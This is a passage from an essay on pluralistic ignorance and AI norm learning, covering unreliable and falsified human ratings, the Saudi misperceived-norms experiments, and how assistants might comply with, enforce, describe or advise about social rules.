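Removing the most inconsistent raters from the harm dataset reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The scale may explain part of this difference, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is not yet clear whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better models.

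Raters may not remember what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers, over a series of pairs, and sometimes to explain their choice. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it, and in 91% of those cases they didn't object. After choosing one answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant praised the other as "specific and accurate", although it was wrong.

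The 91% figure probably exaggerates how little people noticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said that this wasn't the answer they had chosen. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a questionnaire afterwards, and some explanations described the original answer instead of the one on the page. The swaps also came after people had made their choices, so they don't show that the choices were arbitrary. Wu's finding that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%, is more worrying in this respect.

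None of this is preference falsification, because a person who falsifies a preference has a view and hides it. The difference matters when a developer tries to check the ratings:

| The rater | Asked the same question again | Asked in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has no view | May give a very different answer | Still has no view to report |
| Forms a view on the spot | May change the answer if the wording or context changes | May give a different answer, but not because of a hidden view |
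| Hides a view | Gives the same false answer while the pressure lasts | May reveal the real view |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose finding unreliable ratings by checking whether people answer consistently. This should catch many raters without a stable view, but it would probably mistake a falsified preference for a genuine one. If fear of the boss leads an office worker to tell every survey that leaving at five is wrong, the worker's answers will be consistent but insincere.

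Falsified ratings can also do more damage than the same number of random errors. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. If 30% of all ratings are flipped at random, A still gets 62% of the votes. Now suppose 40% of the people who prefer A say B because they think they are supposed to, and everyone else is honest. The share of false ratings is almost the same, at 32%, but A gets only 48% of the votes and loses.

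Developers might not notice either problem. Wu trained reward models, which learn to predict human ratings, on data with randomly swapped labels. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on a standard test fell by less than one percentage point, even though it reversed its ranking on 11% of the test pairs. Swaps that all favoured one side of a moral question might be just as hard to notice, and they would teach the model a systematic error.

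These studies don't show whether raters falsify their preferences. Raters probably have less reason to pretend than the office staff, but other people still see their ratings. If a company checks ratings against its own guidelines and stops giving work to raters who disagree with those guidelines, a rater could meet all four conditions under which Blair and colleagues expect people to distort their answers. The company could test for this by having an outside organisation collect some ratings anonymously and comparing them with ratings it can trace to individual raters.

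## Which should an AI system follow when the two differ?

Suppose the office's scheduling assistant has learned, as the outsider did, that people who leave at five hear jokes about half days, and that sixteen of the twenty staff see nothing wrong with leaving then. A new employee asks it to book a dentist's appointment for half past five. The assistant could follow the rule that colleagues enforce or the opinion that most of them hold, and there are serious arguments for each.

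### The case for following the enforced rule

Other people expect the employee to stay until six and will notice if the employee leaves early, whether or not they mind. An assistant faces similar expectations when it deals with people other than its user. Leibo and colleagues argue that the group's norms then determine what is appropriate, whatever the owner has programmed. But an expectation is a weak reason to follow a rule if the people who hold it would gladly drop the rule, as most of the staff would.

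Shared rules also let people coordinate. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, though few care which. Leibo and colleagues argue that people disagree deeply about values but can live together because norms, courts and legislatures settle their conflicts. They reject the idea that a society has a hidden shared goal for AI systems to discover and serve. *Alignment is social*, a conference talk, likewise proposes that AI systems follow the distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable conduct that people reach through social processes, instead of trying to satisfy individual preferences. A system that estimated everyone's private opinion and acted on the average would bypass those processes.

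Coordination is a good reason to have some rule about closing time, but "everyone is out by five" would serve that purpose just as well. The staff also never settled a disagreement about closing time, because most of them already agree without knowing it. So this argument is much weaker when a rule persists because of a misunderstanding than when it resolves a real conflict.

A better reason is that breaking the rule can hurt the user. A comment in an appraisal can damage someone's career even if the manager who wrote it sees nothing wrong with leaving at five. This premise has the best evidence, because sanctions are what a norm learner can observe. The main danger is that an assistant will overestimate them. The language models that Rai and colleagues tested predicted more punishment than people did, so an assistant might keep its user at work late to avoid criticism that would never have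 come.

Finally, a system that overrides the rule has to guess what people privately think. Communities with opposite opinions can produce the same record of sanctions, and if the system guesses wrong, its user will face people who are sincerely angry. Some alignment researchers argue more broadly that an AI system that learned what not to do might avoid the worst mistakes without working out what people ultimately want. They note that people struggle to state their values, but even children learn not to litter or take other people's things.

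This uncertainty is a reason for caution on both sides, though. An assistant can quietly plan around six o'clock without guessing what anyone thinks. But if it tells the employee that colleagues think it is wrong to leave at five, it is guessing too, and in this office it would be mistaken.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that enforced rules aren't always good. Under the heading "pathological appropriateness", they cite research showing that coworkers ask women more often than men to take on thankless tasks, and that women agree more often. They also point out that people in slave-owning societies considered slavery appropriate.

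### The case against

In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023), Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert imagine an organisation that asks a community which norms its robot should follow. Eighty per cent choose the same norm, but many of them are pretending because of pluralistic ignorance. Coggins and Steinert expect three bad results:

- The robot follows a norm that many members privately dislike. The same can happen if it learns by watching them.
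- The robot becomes false evidence that the norm is popular, because people see yet another member of the community observing it.
- Dissenters feel cut off from a community that in fact agrees with them, and the robot makes them less likely to find one another.

They conclude that such a robot would make the norm harder to abandon.

The claim about learning is well supported in principle, since the norm learners described earlier would misread insincere punishment and silence. Coggins and Steinert argue for the other two claims, about how people respond to the robot, but don't test them. Both are plausible in the office example. If the assistant learned its rule from the jokes, its behaviour adds no new information about what anyone thinks, but an employee who hears the jokes and then sees the assistant assume that everyone stays until six may count the same evidence twice.

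Rai and colleagues have a related worry, that people who often consult overly punitive models may come to think their communities are harsher than they really are. They call this "AI-mediated pluralistic ignorance". Coggins and Steinert's robot prolongs an existing misunderstanding, but a model with this bias could create one where people had judged each other correctly. This too is conjecture, because Rai and colleagues measured what models predict, not how their predictions affect anyone.

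### Do people learn norms from machines?

Both of these worries assume that people treat a machine's behaviour as evidence about their community, which Leibo and colleagues give a reason to doubt. A biased social media feed can make all of a user's friends seem to support some position, but users learn nothing about their friends' views from a conversation with a chatbot. Users may also see the chatbot as a company's representative rather than as someone like themselves. This objection is weaker for an assistant that has read a whole office's messages, since its users could reasonably assume that it has information about what their colleagues think.

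One experiment suggests that a machine's conduct can affect moral judgments. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) showed people a video of a human asking a robot to steal a cash box. The robot responded either in an older style or in a newer one designed to take the morality of the request into account. People who saw the newer response thought it less permissible for the robot to steal the box. So the newer response either strengthened the norm against stealing or avoided weakening it. But the viewers were judging a robot's theft, and the experiment doesn't show that they changed their minds about what other people accept.

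Other research shows that AI can change people's own views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a similarly durable effect on moral values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. These results concern private attitudes, whereas Coggins and Steinert's claim concerns what people think others believe. To test that claim, researchers could ask staff to guess their colleagues' opinions before and after using an assistant that follows the rule.

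A system that follows private opinion can also hold people back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models people whose values adapt to changing conditions while their personal assistants pull them towards the values they used to hold. If we leave out random changes and the influence of friends, the model is

V′ = V + w(E − V) + α(M − V)

M′ = M + λ(V − M)

where V is the user's current value, E is the value that best suits current conditions and M is the assistant's estimate of V. The speed at which the user adapts is w, the assistant's influence is α and the speed at which it updates its estimate is λ.

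Suppose V and M both start at 0 and conditions suddenly change so that E is 1. With w = 0.1, a user without an assistant reaches about 0.65 after ten rounds. With an assistant for which α = 0.3 and λ = 0.05, the user reaches only about 0.29. This assistant copies its user's own opinion, but too slowly. The result depends on the assumption, untested in the model, that the assistant has this much influence.

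### Four things to do with a rule

Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish four things that an assistant can do with a rule:

- It can comply with the rule in its own conduct, for example by treating everyone as available until six.
- It can enforce the rule on others, perhaps by flagging early departures when a manager asks for help with appraisals.
- It can describe the rule to someone who asks how things work in the office.
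- It can advise someone who is deciding whether to follow it.

The reasons for following the enforced rule mostly support complying with it. By complying, the assistant avoids trouble for its user and doesn't have to guess what anyone thinks.

Enforcement needs a better justification. It adds a sanction that people and other norm learners can see, and in the office example it benefits only the four objectors. Leibo and colleagues note that machines already sanction people by refusing requests or criticising users' plans. They can imagine good uses, such as an artificial teacher correcting disruptive children, but they think people would need a well-designed way to decide what machines should sanction. The idea of a government ordering all language models to correct impolite citizens strikes them as fairly dystopian. An assistant that isn't sure whether people sincerely support a rule can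 usually leave enforcement to them.

When an assistant describes a rule, it doesn't have to choose between what people enforce and what they privately think, because both are facts it can report. Rai and colleagues asked separately what observers would do and what they should do, and an assistant can separate these questions too. It could tell the new employee that people who leave at five often hear jokes about it, and that the jokes may not show what colleagues think. It can add that most of them don't mind if it has good survey evidence for that.

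Good advice depends on who is asking. The new employee may want to postpone the dentist's appointment until after the probation period. The head of department risks much less by leaving at five, and might make it easier for everyone else to do the same. In both cases the assistant can explain the likely consequences and let the person choose.

### Parents who hit their children

In some communities that seem to approve of hitting children, most parents privately disagree with it. Coggins and Steinert take this example from Bicchieri, who found that these parents fear other parents will think they are weak or uncaring if they stop. An assistant that learned from what these parents do and say in public might tell a new father that a good parent hits a disobedient child.

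The arguments for following the enforced rule are weak here. A family's discipline doesn't have to match its neighbours' to work. A parent who breaks the rule may lose some respect, but following it hurts a child who had no say in it. So an assistant shouldn't recommend hitting, even to protect its user's reputation. It could suggest other kinds of discipline and help the father think about what to say to critical relatives. If a local survey shows that most parents disagree with hitting, telling him so may also ease the pressure he feels.

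*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The difference fits Bicchieri's account but doesn't prove it, because one figure counts children and the other counts adults, and because a parent may hit a child in anger without fearing anyone's judgment.

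In some countries, most adults think physical punishment of children is necessary. Public rules and private opinion may agree there, but the child is hurt just as much. The harm is therefore the assistant's reason not to recommend hitting, and parents' private opinions mainly affect how easy it would be to change the practice.

### Prejudice that people keep to themselves

Private opinion can also be worse than the public rule. If people keep a prejudice to themselves because others would condemn it, an AI system that followed their private views would act on that prejudice even though the public norm discourages it.

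Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested how quickly such a norm can weaken. In the two weeks before the 2016 US presidential election, they recruited 458 people online in eight states where forecasters gave Donald Trump a 100% chance of winning. They offered nearly all the participants a dollar to authorise a donation, at the researchers' expense, to an organisation that strongly opposed immigration.

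Half of the participants learned that their choice would be anonymous. The rest learned that a researcher might contact them to check their answers. Before choosing, half of each group read that Trump was certain to win their state. After the election, some of those who hadn't read the forecast took part again. The table gives the share who authorised the donation.

| | Anonymous | A researcher might contact them |
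|---|---|---|
| Before the election, without the forecast | 54% | 34% |
| Before the election, with the forecast | 47% | 46% |
| After the election, without the forecast | 49% | 48% |

At first, the prospect of talking to a researcher deterred many people. Both the forecast and Trump's victory removed this effect. The anonymous rates didn't rise, so Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the news made hostile views easier to express without making more people hold them. The forecast changed people's beliefs only slightly. Their average guess at the share of people in their state who would agree with a harsh statement about immigrants rose from 64% to 68%.

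The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Neither increase in the right-hand column quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 274 people the researchers recruited before the election on the preregistered dates, the forecast narrowed the gap by only about eight points, which could easily be chance. Some participants may have just wanted the dollar, so the left-hand column doesn't measure how many were xenophobic. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) reach the same conclusion about expression in the version they published in the *American Economic Review*. The online experiment in that version had 1,600 participants, according to the American Economic Association's *Mainstreaming the extreme* (2020).

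In a second experiment, Americans who opposed banning minarets decided how much money to share with an anonymous Swiss person. They gave less if they learned that this person supported Switzerland's ban, but the amount rose if they also learned that 57.5% of Swiss respondents supported it. The 57.5% figure made no difference when the researchers stressed that the Swiss person had given the opinion anonymously. People seem to forgive an unpleasant opinion if the speaker may only have been trying to fit in. The norm learners in earlier sections don't make this allowance.

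A system that learned norms from only the right-hand column would probably conclude that people had become more hostile to immigrants, although their anonymous choices show no such change. An assistant could also make users more willing to act openly on a prejudice by telling them that many of their neighbours share it. News that most colleagues privately agree would free the office workers from a rule they dislike, but similar news seems to have freed people here to act on their hostility.

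The restraint may also affect what people come to believe. Sunstein (2018), in *Unleashed*, argues that weakening a norm can create new preferences as well as release hidden ones. Leibo and colleagues recount the case of a man who began exchanging racist memes with a friend as a joke and, over six months, came to believe them. They fear that a companion AI that mirrors its user could have the same effect, because users may take its replies as a sign that their community accepts such views. They suggest that such systems should reflect wider social norms and gently object when a user breaks them, for instance by pointing out that a remark may hurt others. Some enforcement by a machine may therefore be reasonable in this case.

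But public norms can also be less kind than private opinions. In the 1968 survey of white Americans described earlier, people greatly overestimated how many others wanted strict segregation, so accurate information would have weakened the segregationists' position. Earlier in American history, as Coggins and Steinert point out, white people generally did support segregation, and a robot that followed the majority's sincere opinion would have supported it too. An assistant needs to know what a norm restrains before it can tell whether weakening that norm would do good.

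### Dissent under a repressive government

Under a repressive government, people may publicly praise rulers they despise. Bursztyn and colleagues cite Kuran's argument that many Soviet citizens in the late 1980s opposed the regime but thought others supported it. Leibo and colleagues use a similar case to show how appropriateness can do harm, because people may never find out how unpopular their government is if discussing politics is inappropriate.

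An assistant that acted on private opinion could get people arrested. Suppose it correctly infers that everyone in a building dislikes the government, and drafts a frank message from its user to the neighbours. Even if every neighbour agrees with the message, the police may read it and arrest the user. In the office example, most people would leave at five if they knew what their colleagues thought, but knowing what the neighbours think doesn't remove the risk of punishment, because the state can punish people without the neighbours' support.

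So the assistant should probably help its user avoid dangerous statements, and should not make any on the user's behalf. That does not justify helping to enforce the rule. An assistant that scolded its user for criticising the government, or reported the criticism, would help keep everyone else silent. *Social Norms and Social Roles* (Sunstein, 1996) argues that social conditions can be more fragile than they look, because they depend on norms that people may have little allegiance to. But an assistant can't know when it has become safe to speak, and its user would be the one harmed by a mistake.

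Learning people's private attitudes can also endanger them. An estimate that 70% of a city opposes the government may be fairly safe to publish, but the police could use a list of residents who probably oppose it to target them. A developer who wants to correct for insincere sanctions should therefore estimate the opinions of groups and avoid storing guesses about individuals.

Describing public opinion honestly may be illegal in such a country. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require a system to leave something out from laws that require it to say something false. They would let a system comply with the first kind as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where it can. The system should respond to the second kind by declining to discuss the topic, if the law allows silence. If the law requires the false statement, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

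Across these cases, the reasonable answers differ a good deal:

| | Comply? | Enforce? | Describe | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office at five | Usually | No | Report the jokes, and the doubt about their sincerity | Explain the risk to this employee's career |
| Hitting children | No | No | Report local opinion, if there is good evidence | Suggest other discipline, and ways to answer critics |
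| Not expressing prejudice | Yes | Gently, with its own user | Answer honestly, without treating popularity as approval | Point out whom a remark may hurt |
| Not criticising the government | Where a breach would endanger people | No | Stay silent if necessary, but don't lie | Explain the danger, and protect the user's privacy |

### Aligning AI to people's aspirations

The table depends on judgments about harm and honesty, which neither the sanction record nor a survey of private opinion can provide. Kazeev and Phan would build some of these judgments into AI systems from the start. They argue that developers should not train AI on the preferences people reveal through ratings and behaviour, because people often reward flattery, tolerate corruption and spread falsehoods while saying they want something better. They think AI should follow what people aspire to when they reflect on the kind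 of AI they want.

One proposal is to hold all AI systems to a fixed minimum standard. A system must try to solve the user's problem while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. If it meets that standard, it can adapt to local culture. It can freely change its language and manners, and it can reflect real disagreements about values, such as how much adults owe their ageing parents. But it should not help someone pay a bribe just because bribery is normal where they live.

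One of their examples is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get a job. About nine in ten survey respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common. Kazeev and Phan think people adapt to it because their institutions are unfair, and that an AI system that helped them adapt would keep those institutions going. Their argument is similar to Coggins and Steinert's about unpopular norms, but it doesn't require anyone to be mistaken about what others think.

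Critics can object that a small group of developers has no right to set the floor, while adding up everyone's preferences at least gives everyone a say. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that developers today count only the preferences of the people their budgets happened to cover. They want developers to publish the floor and let others challenge it. Coggins and Steinert's warning about paternalism still applies, however. They argue that a robot that imposes even beneficial norms on people for their own good takes away choices that belong to them.

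Another objection is that the floor itself reflects the culture of the modern West. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a tradition, but argue that each part of the floor can be tested by something other than its popularity. For example, facts can show that a statement is false even if everyone in a country believes it. Leibo and colleagues are more sceptical of any search for a common moral core. People feel violations of their own culture's particular rules as strongly as violations of rules that all cultures share, so a morality limited to the shared rules would leave out much of what they care about.

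Another problem is commercial, since users may prefer an assistant that flatters them. Kazeev and Phan answer that AI companies already treat flattery as a defect, even though their training methods encourage it.

The floor also settles less than it first appears to. It doesn't determine when people should leave the office, though it does forbid the assistant from misreporting what the staff think. Kazeev and Phan use violence against children as a leading example of a popular practice that AI should not endorse, but by their own count, hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An assistant can discuss it without lying or breaking the law, so the floor has to exclude it through competence, on the grounds that it has bad results for the child. But they also say that the user's goal determines which results count, and that where people dispute the goal, the choice is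 a legitimate disagreement about values. A parent who wants immediate obedience could exploit this. To rule out hitting, the floor would need an explicit commitment to protect people other than the user. Much the same is true of legal expressions of prejudice.

People's aspirations can also be hard to find out. An older proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", would have AI pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Leibo and colleagues object that this treats every moral disagreement as a misunderstanding that better thinking would remove. Kazeev and Phan object that someone would still have to work out what people would want. Kazeev and Phan try to avoid this problem by using tests that don't depend on anyone's wishes, but they also defend the floor as a summary of what people aspire to. People face the same pressures when they state their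 aspirations as when they say anything else in public. If the founder asked the office staff at a meeting what kind of workplace they aspired to, most would probably praise dedication and stay until six.

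## How can a wrong inference be corrected?

Telling the office staff that sixteen of them accept leaving at five might stop the jokes, but the scheduling assistant would still have a long record of jokes to learn from. Changing the assistant's estimate would not correct the staff's mistaken beliefs about one another. Researchers know much more about correcting people than about correcting norm learners.

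### The Saudi experiments

The best evidence that accurate information can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives did. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men met in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew half of the others. They answered anonymously on their phones whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room had said yes. The closest guess won a $20 gift card.

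Overall, 87% of the men said yes, but their average guess was 63%. Most therefore seem to have known that yes was the majority answer, but 72% underestimated the size of the majority.

A random half of the men then saw a chart of the true figures for their own session. Next, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that sends women job openings. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men and got usable answers from 381 of them.

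| | Men who saw no figures | Men who saw the true figures |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Months later: wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign her up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support for women working | 43.9% | 56.6% |

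Chance could easily explain the difference in employment, but probably not the others. The sign-up rate rose from 21% to 34% among men who had not overestimated support, and fell slightly, from 31% to 28%, among men who had. This is what we would expect if the chart worked by correcting a mistake, although the difference in its effect on the two groups is not statistically significant.

The chart might also have changed what the men themselves thought. Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask the men for their opinions again, but the effect was the same size among those who had supported women working from the start. They also found little evidence that the men had taken the figures as a sign that more employers would hire women.

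The later results rely on husbands' reports of their wives' job searches, and the husbands may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The last row of the table suggests that the correction was incomplete. Men who had seen support of around 87% in their session guessed a few months later that 57% of their neighbours agreed. That guess was probably still too low. Neighbours are a broader group, with more older men, but an earlier national survey had found 74% support even among men over 35.

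A second experiment measured behavior instead of self-reports. A Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work as interviewers, either by phone from home for 200 riyals or in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus transport. Half of them first heard that 82% of young married men in a national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. Of the women who heard this, 33% chose the malls and 27% turned up to work there, compared with 18% and 15% of the others. The company gave a true figure to people about to make a decision, which is close to what an assistant could do when giving advice.

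Conversation might correct some of these mistakes without any experiment. In a later survey of 703 married men, those whose male friends and relatives discussed the subject very often underestimated support by about 4 points on average, compared with 40 points among those who discussed it very rarely. But the underestimation could instead be the cause of the silence, because a man who expects disapproval has a reason to avoid the subject.

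### Corrections that failed or faded

Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, surveyed 477 students at King Saud University in Riyadh three times during 2020. These students also underestimated support for women working outside the home. But 86% of the men and 77% of the women said that family life suffers if a mother has a full-time job, and most students thought that a preschool child was likely to suffer if the mother worked. The students judged their peers' views on these two questions fairly accurately, and those who were wrong mostly overestimated how relaxed their peers were about working mothers.

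People can misjudge their community's views on one question and judge them correctly on a closely related one. A learner that found a hidden majority of these students in favour of women working would be wrong to infer that most of them also privately accepted working mothers.

In the third survey, half of the students learned how many of their fellow students supported women working. This had no effect on their own opinions, no strong effect on how likely they thought they were to have a job at 25 or 30, and no effect on what they would pay for help with a CV. It did change their guesses about each other's views on preschool children. Students who had the information guessed that 21% of male students rejected the idea that such a child suffers when the mother works, compared with a guess of 29% among students who didn't have it.

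Alkhuzam and colleagues call this a negative spillover. It came only from the male students' guesses, and one explanation they offer is that young men prefer to believe that mothers will not compete for jobs. But the information may not have left anyone more mistaken. In the first survey, 24% of male students held the view in question, so the lower guess was no further from the truth than the higher one.

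The information had little effect here partly because only 5% of the students were married, so most were predicting a distant future instead of deciding about a job. The survey also reminded them of the family concerns that most of them shared. For the Riyadh experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues report no striking difference between households with and without children, though some effects looked weaker in those with children. Alkhuzam and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they add that the effect came mainly from men without children.

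Correcting students' beliefs had more effect in another Saudi study, *Information and Social Norms* (2020). The women in it underestimated how many of their female peers expected to work, and learning the truth raised their own expectations of working. They learned what their peers planned to do, while the King Saud students learned what theirs approved of. But the researchers also gave the women information about the labour market, so we can't tell from comparing the two studies whether peers' plans or peers' approval matters more.

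The effect of a correction can also fade. Alkhuzam and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Bursztyn and David Yang, which found that such corrections have larger effects on immediate outcomes than on later ones, where the effects are small. The rise in job applications months after the Riyadh sessions may therefore be unusual. A developer who corrects a misperception once should check later whether it has come back.

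### When everyone knows and nobody moves

Even a lasting correction may fail if nobody wants to be the first to act on it. Duffy and Lafky (2021) studied this problem in *Social Conformity Under Evolving Private Preferences*, using a laboratory game in which they could set and change players' preferences. They put 288 students into 24 groups of twelve. In each of 20 rounds, every player chose X or Y and then saw how many others had chosen each. All the players preferred X at first, then switched one by one to preferring Y. Each player knew only their own preference.

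A player who chose their preferred option earned $9 multiplied by the share of the group that made the same choice. For the other option, the amount multiplied was $3 in half of the groups and $6.43 in the rest. Players in the $6.43 groups therefore gave up little by going along with a choice they disliked.

Suppose all twelve players in a $6.43 group now prefer Y, but eleven still choose X. The twelfth earns $6.43 by also choosing X and only $0.75 by choosing Y. Choosing Y earns more than choosing X only if at least five others choose Y in the same round. In a $3 group, three others are enough.

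All twelve of the $3 groups and ten of the twelve $6.43 groups eventually moved to Y. The other two chose X almost always through two full games, long after every member had come to prefer Y. In one of these groups, the players knew that exactly one person's preference changed each round, so they could work out that by round 13 nobody preferred X. They all still chose X and earned about $6.43 a round when they could have earned $9.

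Strong pressure to conform also changed how the successful groups moved. When Duffy and Lafky repeated the game with the same players, and preferences changed on a known schedule, it took six rounds on average before a quarter of a $3 group chose Y, and another four before everyone did. In the $6.43 groups, the start took more than ten rounds, but the rest followed within about one. (These averages treat the stuck group as if it had switched just after the game ended.)

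In half of the groups, preferences had only a 75% chance of changing each round, so players couldn't be sure how many others had changed. This uncertainty made no detectable difference once Duffy and Lafky allowed for the slower pace of change, although with six groups per condition they could have missed a modest effect. An experiment by Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020) seems to conflict with this result. As Duffy and Lafky describe it, players chose between two doors without knowing which one others preferred, and the better door changed halfway through without warning. Bad norms were more likely to survive when players were uncertain about one another's preferences and the reward for matching was high.

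The two results may be compatible. Duffy and Lafky's players always knew that preferences were moving towards Y and roughly how fast, while Smerdon and colleagues' players had no reason to expect a change. Knowing that opinion is shifting may be enough to get most groups to switch, even if nobody knows exactly how many players prefer Y. In both experiments, strong rewards for conformity helped the old choice survive.

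In the office, then, publishing the survey could leave all sixteen accepters waiting for someone else to leave at five. The staff might do better to agree on a date as well, so that several leave together. Duffy and Lafky's game had no stage for making such agreements, so it can't show how much they would help. In YS's simulated groups, the results of an anonymous poll often failed to set off a cascade, which is another reason not to rely on the figures alone.

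### Strict and flexible cultures

The best remedy may depend on how strictly a society enforces its norms. Gavrilets and colleagues predict that in tight cultures, where deviance brings heavy penalties, the most useful step is to make speaking up less risky, for example through anonymity or legal protection. For loose cultures, one part of their paper recommends explaining the benefits of the new norm, and another recommends sharing accurate information about people's opinions. In cultures between the two, they expect a combination of direct benefits and visible support from peers to work best. These predictions come from their model and have not been tested in the field.

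The Saudi experiments don't fit this scheme well. Accurate information alone changed behaviour in a country with strong gender norms, where under the model we would expect reducing the penalties for dissent to do more. This doesn't clearly contradict the model, because tightness describes how a society treats norms in general, and the experiments didn't test reducing the penalties.

The model's own equation also suggests a problem with making speech cheaper. Return to the office workers who believe that colleagues on average favour staying late (ỹ = −0.6), and suppose that protections reduce the cost of taking sides from 0.3 to 0.1. If the other settings stay as before, the workers' choices depend on how strongly they favour leaving at five, which is y:

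| Support for leaving at five (y) | Cost 0.3 | Cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Criticise people who leave | Criticise people who leave |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Say nothing | Criticise people who leave |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Say nothing | Say nothing |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Say nothing | Defend people who leave |
| Above 0.9 | Defend people who leave | Defend people who leave |

The lower cost lets some committed dissenters speak up, but it also leads some mild dissenters who had stayed silent to criticise leaving at five, even though they favour it. If the workers instead learned that opinion was evenly balanced (ỹ = 0), none of those who favour leaving at five would criticise it at either cost. So it may be better to correct beliefs before encouraging everyone to speak, or to protect only the people who speak against the rule. However, the table covers a single moment, and over time the new defenders of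 leaving at five could change what everyone else believes.

### Changing what the learner infers

Most remedies for norm learners are still proposals. One is to estimate separately, for each kind of conduct, how often people sanction it, how many privately reject it and how many they think reject it. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier combines these in a single output or leaves them out. For the office, the figures would be twelve, four and fifteen out of twenty. If the assistant then receives the survey results, it can lower its estimate of private objection and still predict jokes until they stop. A learner with only one estimate would have to ignore the survey or combine it with the jokes into a figure that described neither.

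Another change is to treat silence as missing data. This takes more than deleting the silent occasions. Take the office where seventeen of the twenty staff privately object to senior people taking credit for juniors' work, and suppose that a few have started to speak. If each objector complains on 2% of occasions and each of the other three defends the practice on 10%, then 100 occasions produce about 34 complaints and 30 defences. A learner that dropped the silences would put disapproval at 53%, when it is 85%. To get the right answer, it has to divide each count by that side's rate of speaking:

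34 / 0.02 = 1,700 and 30 / 0.10 = 300, so disapproval = 1,700 / (1,700 + 300) = 85%.

The learner can't read those rates from the record, so it would need outside evidence to estimate them.

A learner could also consider why someone punishes. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that future work add sanctions to their framework, which would let researchers separate the evidence a sanction gives that a norm exists from the motive it gives people to comply. They also suggest that future work distinguish agents who punish because they care about the rule from agents who punish strategically, to signal support for it and influence what others believe.

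Here is how such a learner might interpret one joke. Using q for the share who disapprove, and d₁ and d₀ for how often disapprovers and tolerators criticise, the chance that a critic is sincere is

q·d₁ / (q·d₁ + (1 − q)·d₀)

In the office, q = 0.2, d₁ = 1 and d₀ = 0.5, so the chance that a criticism is sincere is one in three. If disapprovers criticise 80% of the time and tolerators only 5% among close friends, where nobody has to impress anyone, criticism of the same joke there would be sincere with a probability of 0.8. A learner that recorded the audience could therefore give more weight to remarks made when people had little to gain from pretending. It would still need good estimates of the rates of criticism in each setting, and it might have to read private conversations to get them.

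When the estimate remains uncertain, the learner can ask people directly. Questions are most useful when the majority view is unclear from the record and the answer would change what the learner does. In a large firm, asking 50 randomly chosen people who answered honestly would give a margin of error of at most about 14 percentage points, enough to tell 20% from 60%. In an office of twenty, the learner would have to ask almost everyone.

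The Riyadh experiment offers a practical way to ask people about their private views. The local surveyors had the men's names and phone numbers but never saw their answers. The researchers had the answers and only the last three digits of each number, which was enough to match later phone interviews to the original responses. Someone with both files could have identified about 95% of the men, so their privacy depended on keeping the files apart. An assistant that asks the questions, stores the answers and runs on the employer's own system has no such separation.

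In the meantime, the learner should hold back from enforcing the rule. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that most people sincerely support the rule, that enforcing an unwanted rule does harm W, and that failing to enforce a wanted one does harm M. Enforcement is then worthwhile only if

p > W / (W + M)

If W is four times M, the learner needs to be more than 80% sure before it sanctions anyone. It can set a lower threshold for its own compliance with the rule. It should also leave its own sanctions out of the record it learns from, or it could mistake its past guesses for the community's opinion.

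A learner that keeps changing its mind about whether to follow a real norm can also help to erase it. In another of Oldenburg and Tan's experiments, new learners gradually replaced experienced agents, and every ten steps each agent resampled the rules it would follow according to its current beliefs. A ban on overharvesting apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties such as cleaning the river disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Oldenburg and Tan think this was partly because agents abandoned a duty halfway through when they happened not to resample it, which gave newcomers less to learn from.

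The learner must also detect when people have changed. If a group switches from X to Y in round eleven, a learner that weights every round equally will not have as much evidence for Y as for X until round twenty. Giving recent evidence more weight solves this problem, but a correction that soon fades can then mislead the learner more easily.

None of the learners built by Vinitsky and colleagues, Oldenburg and Tan, or Tan and Ong combines these changes, so their results can't show how well the combination would work. A useful trial would run an old and a redesigned learner through the two-community test proposed earlier for language models and count how many survey questions the redesigned learner needed to tell the communities apart.

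### The risks of revealing private opinion

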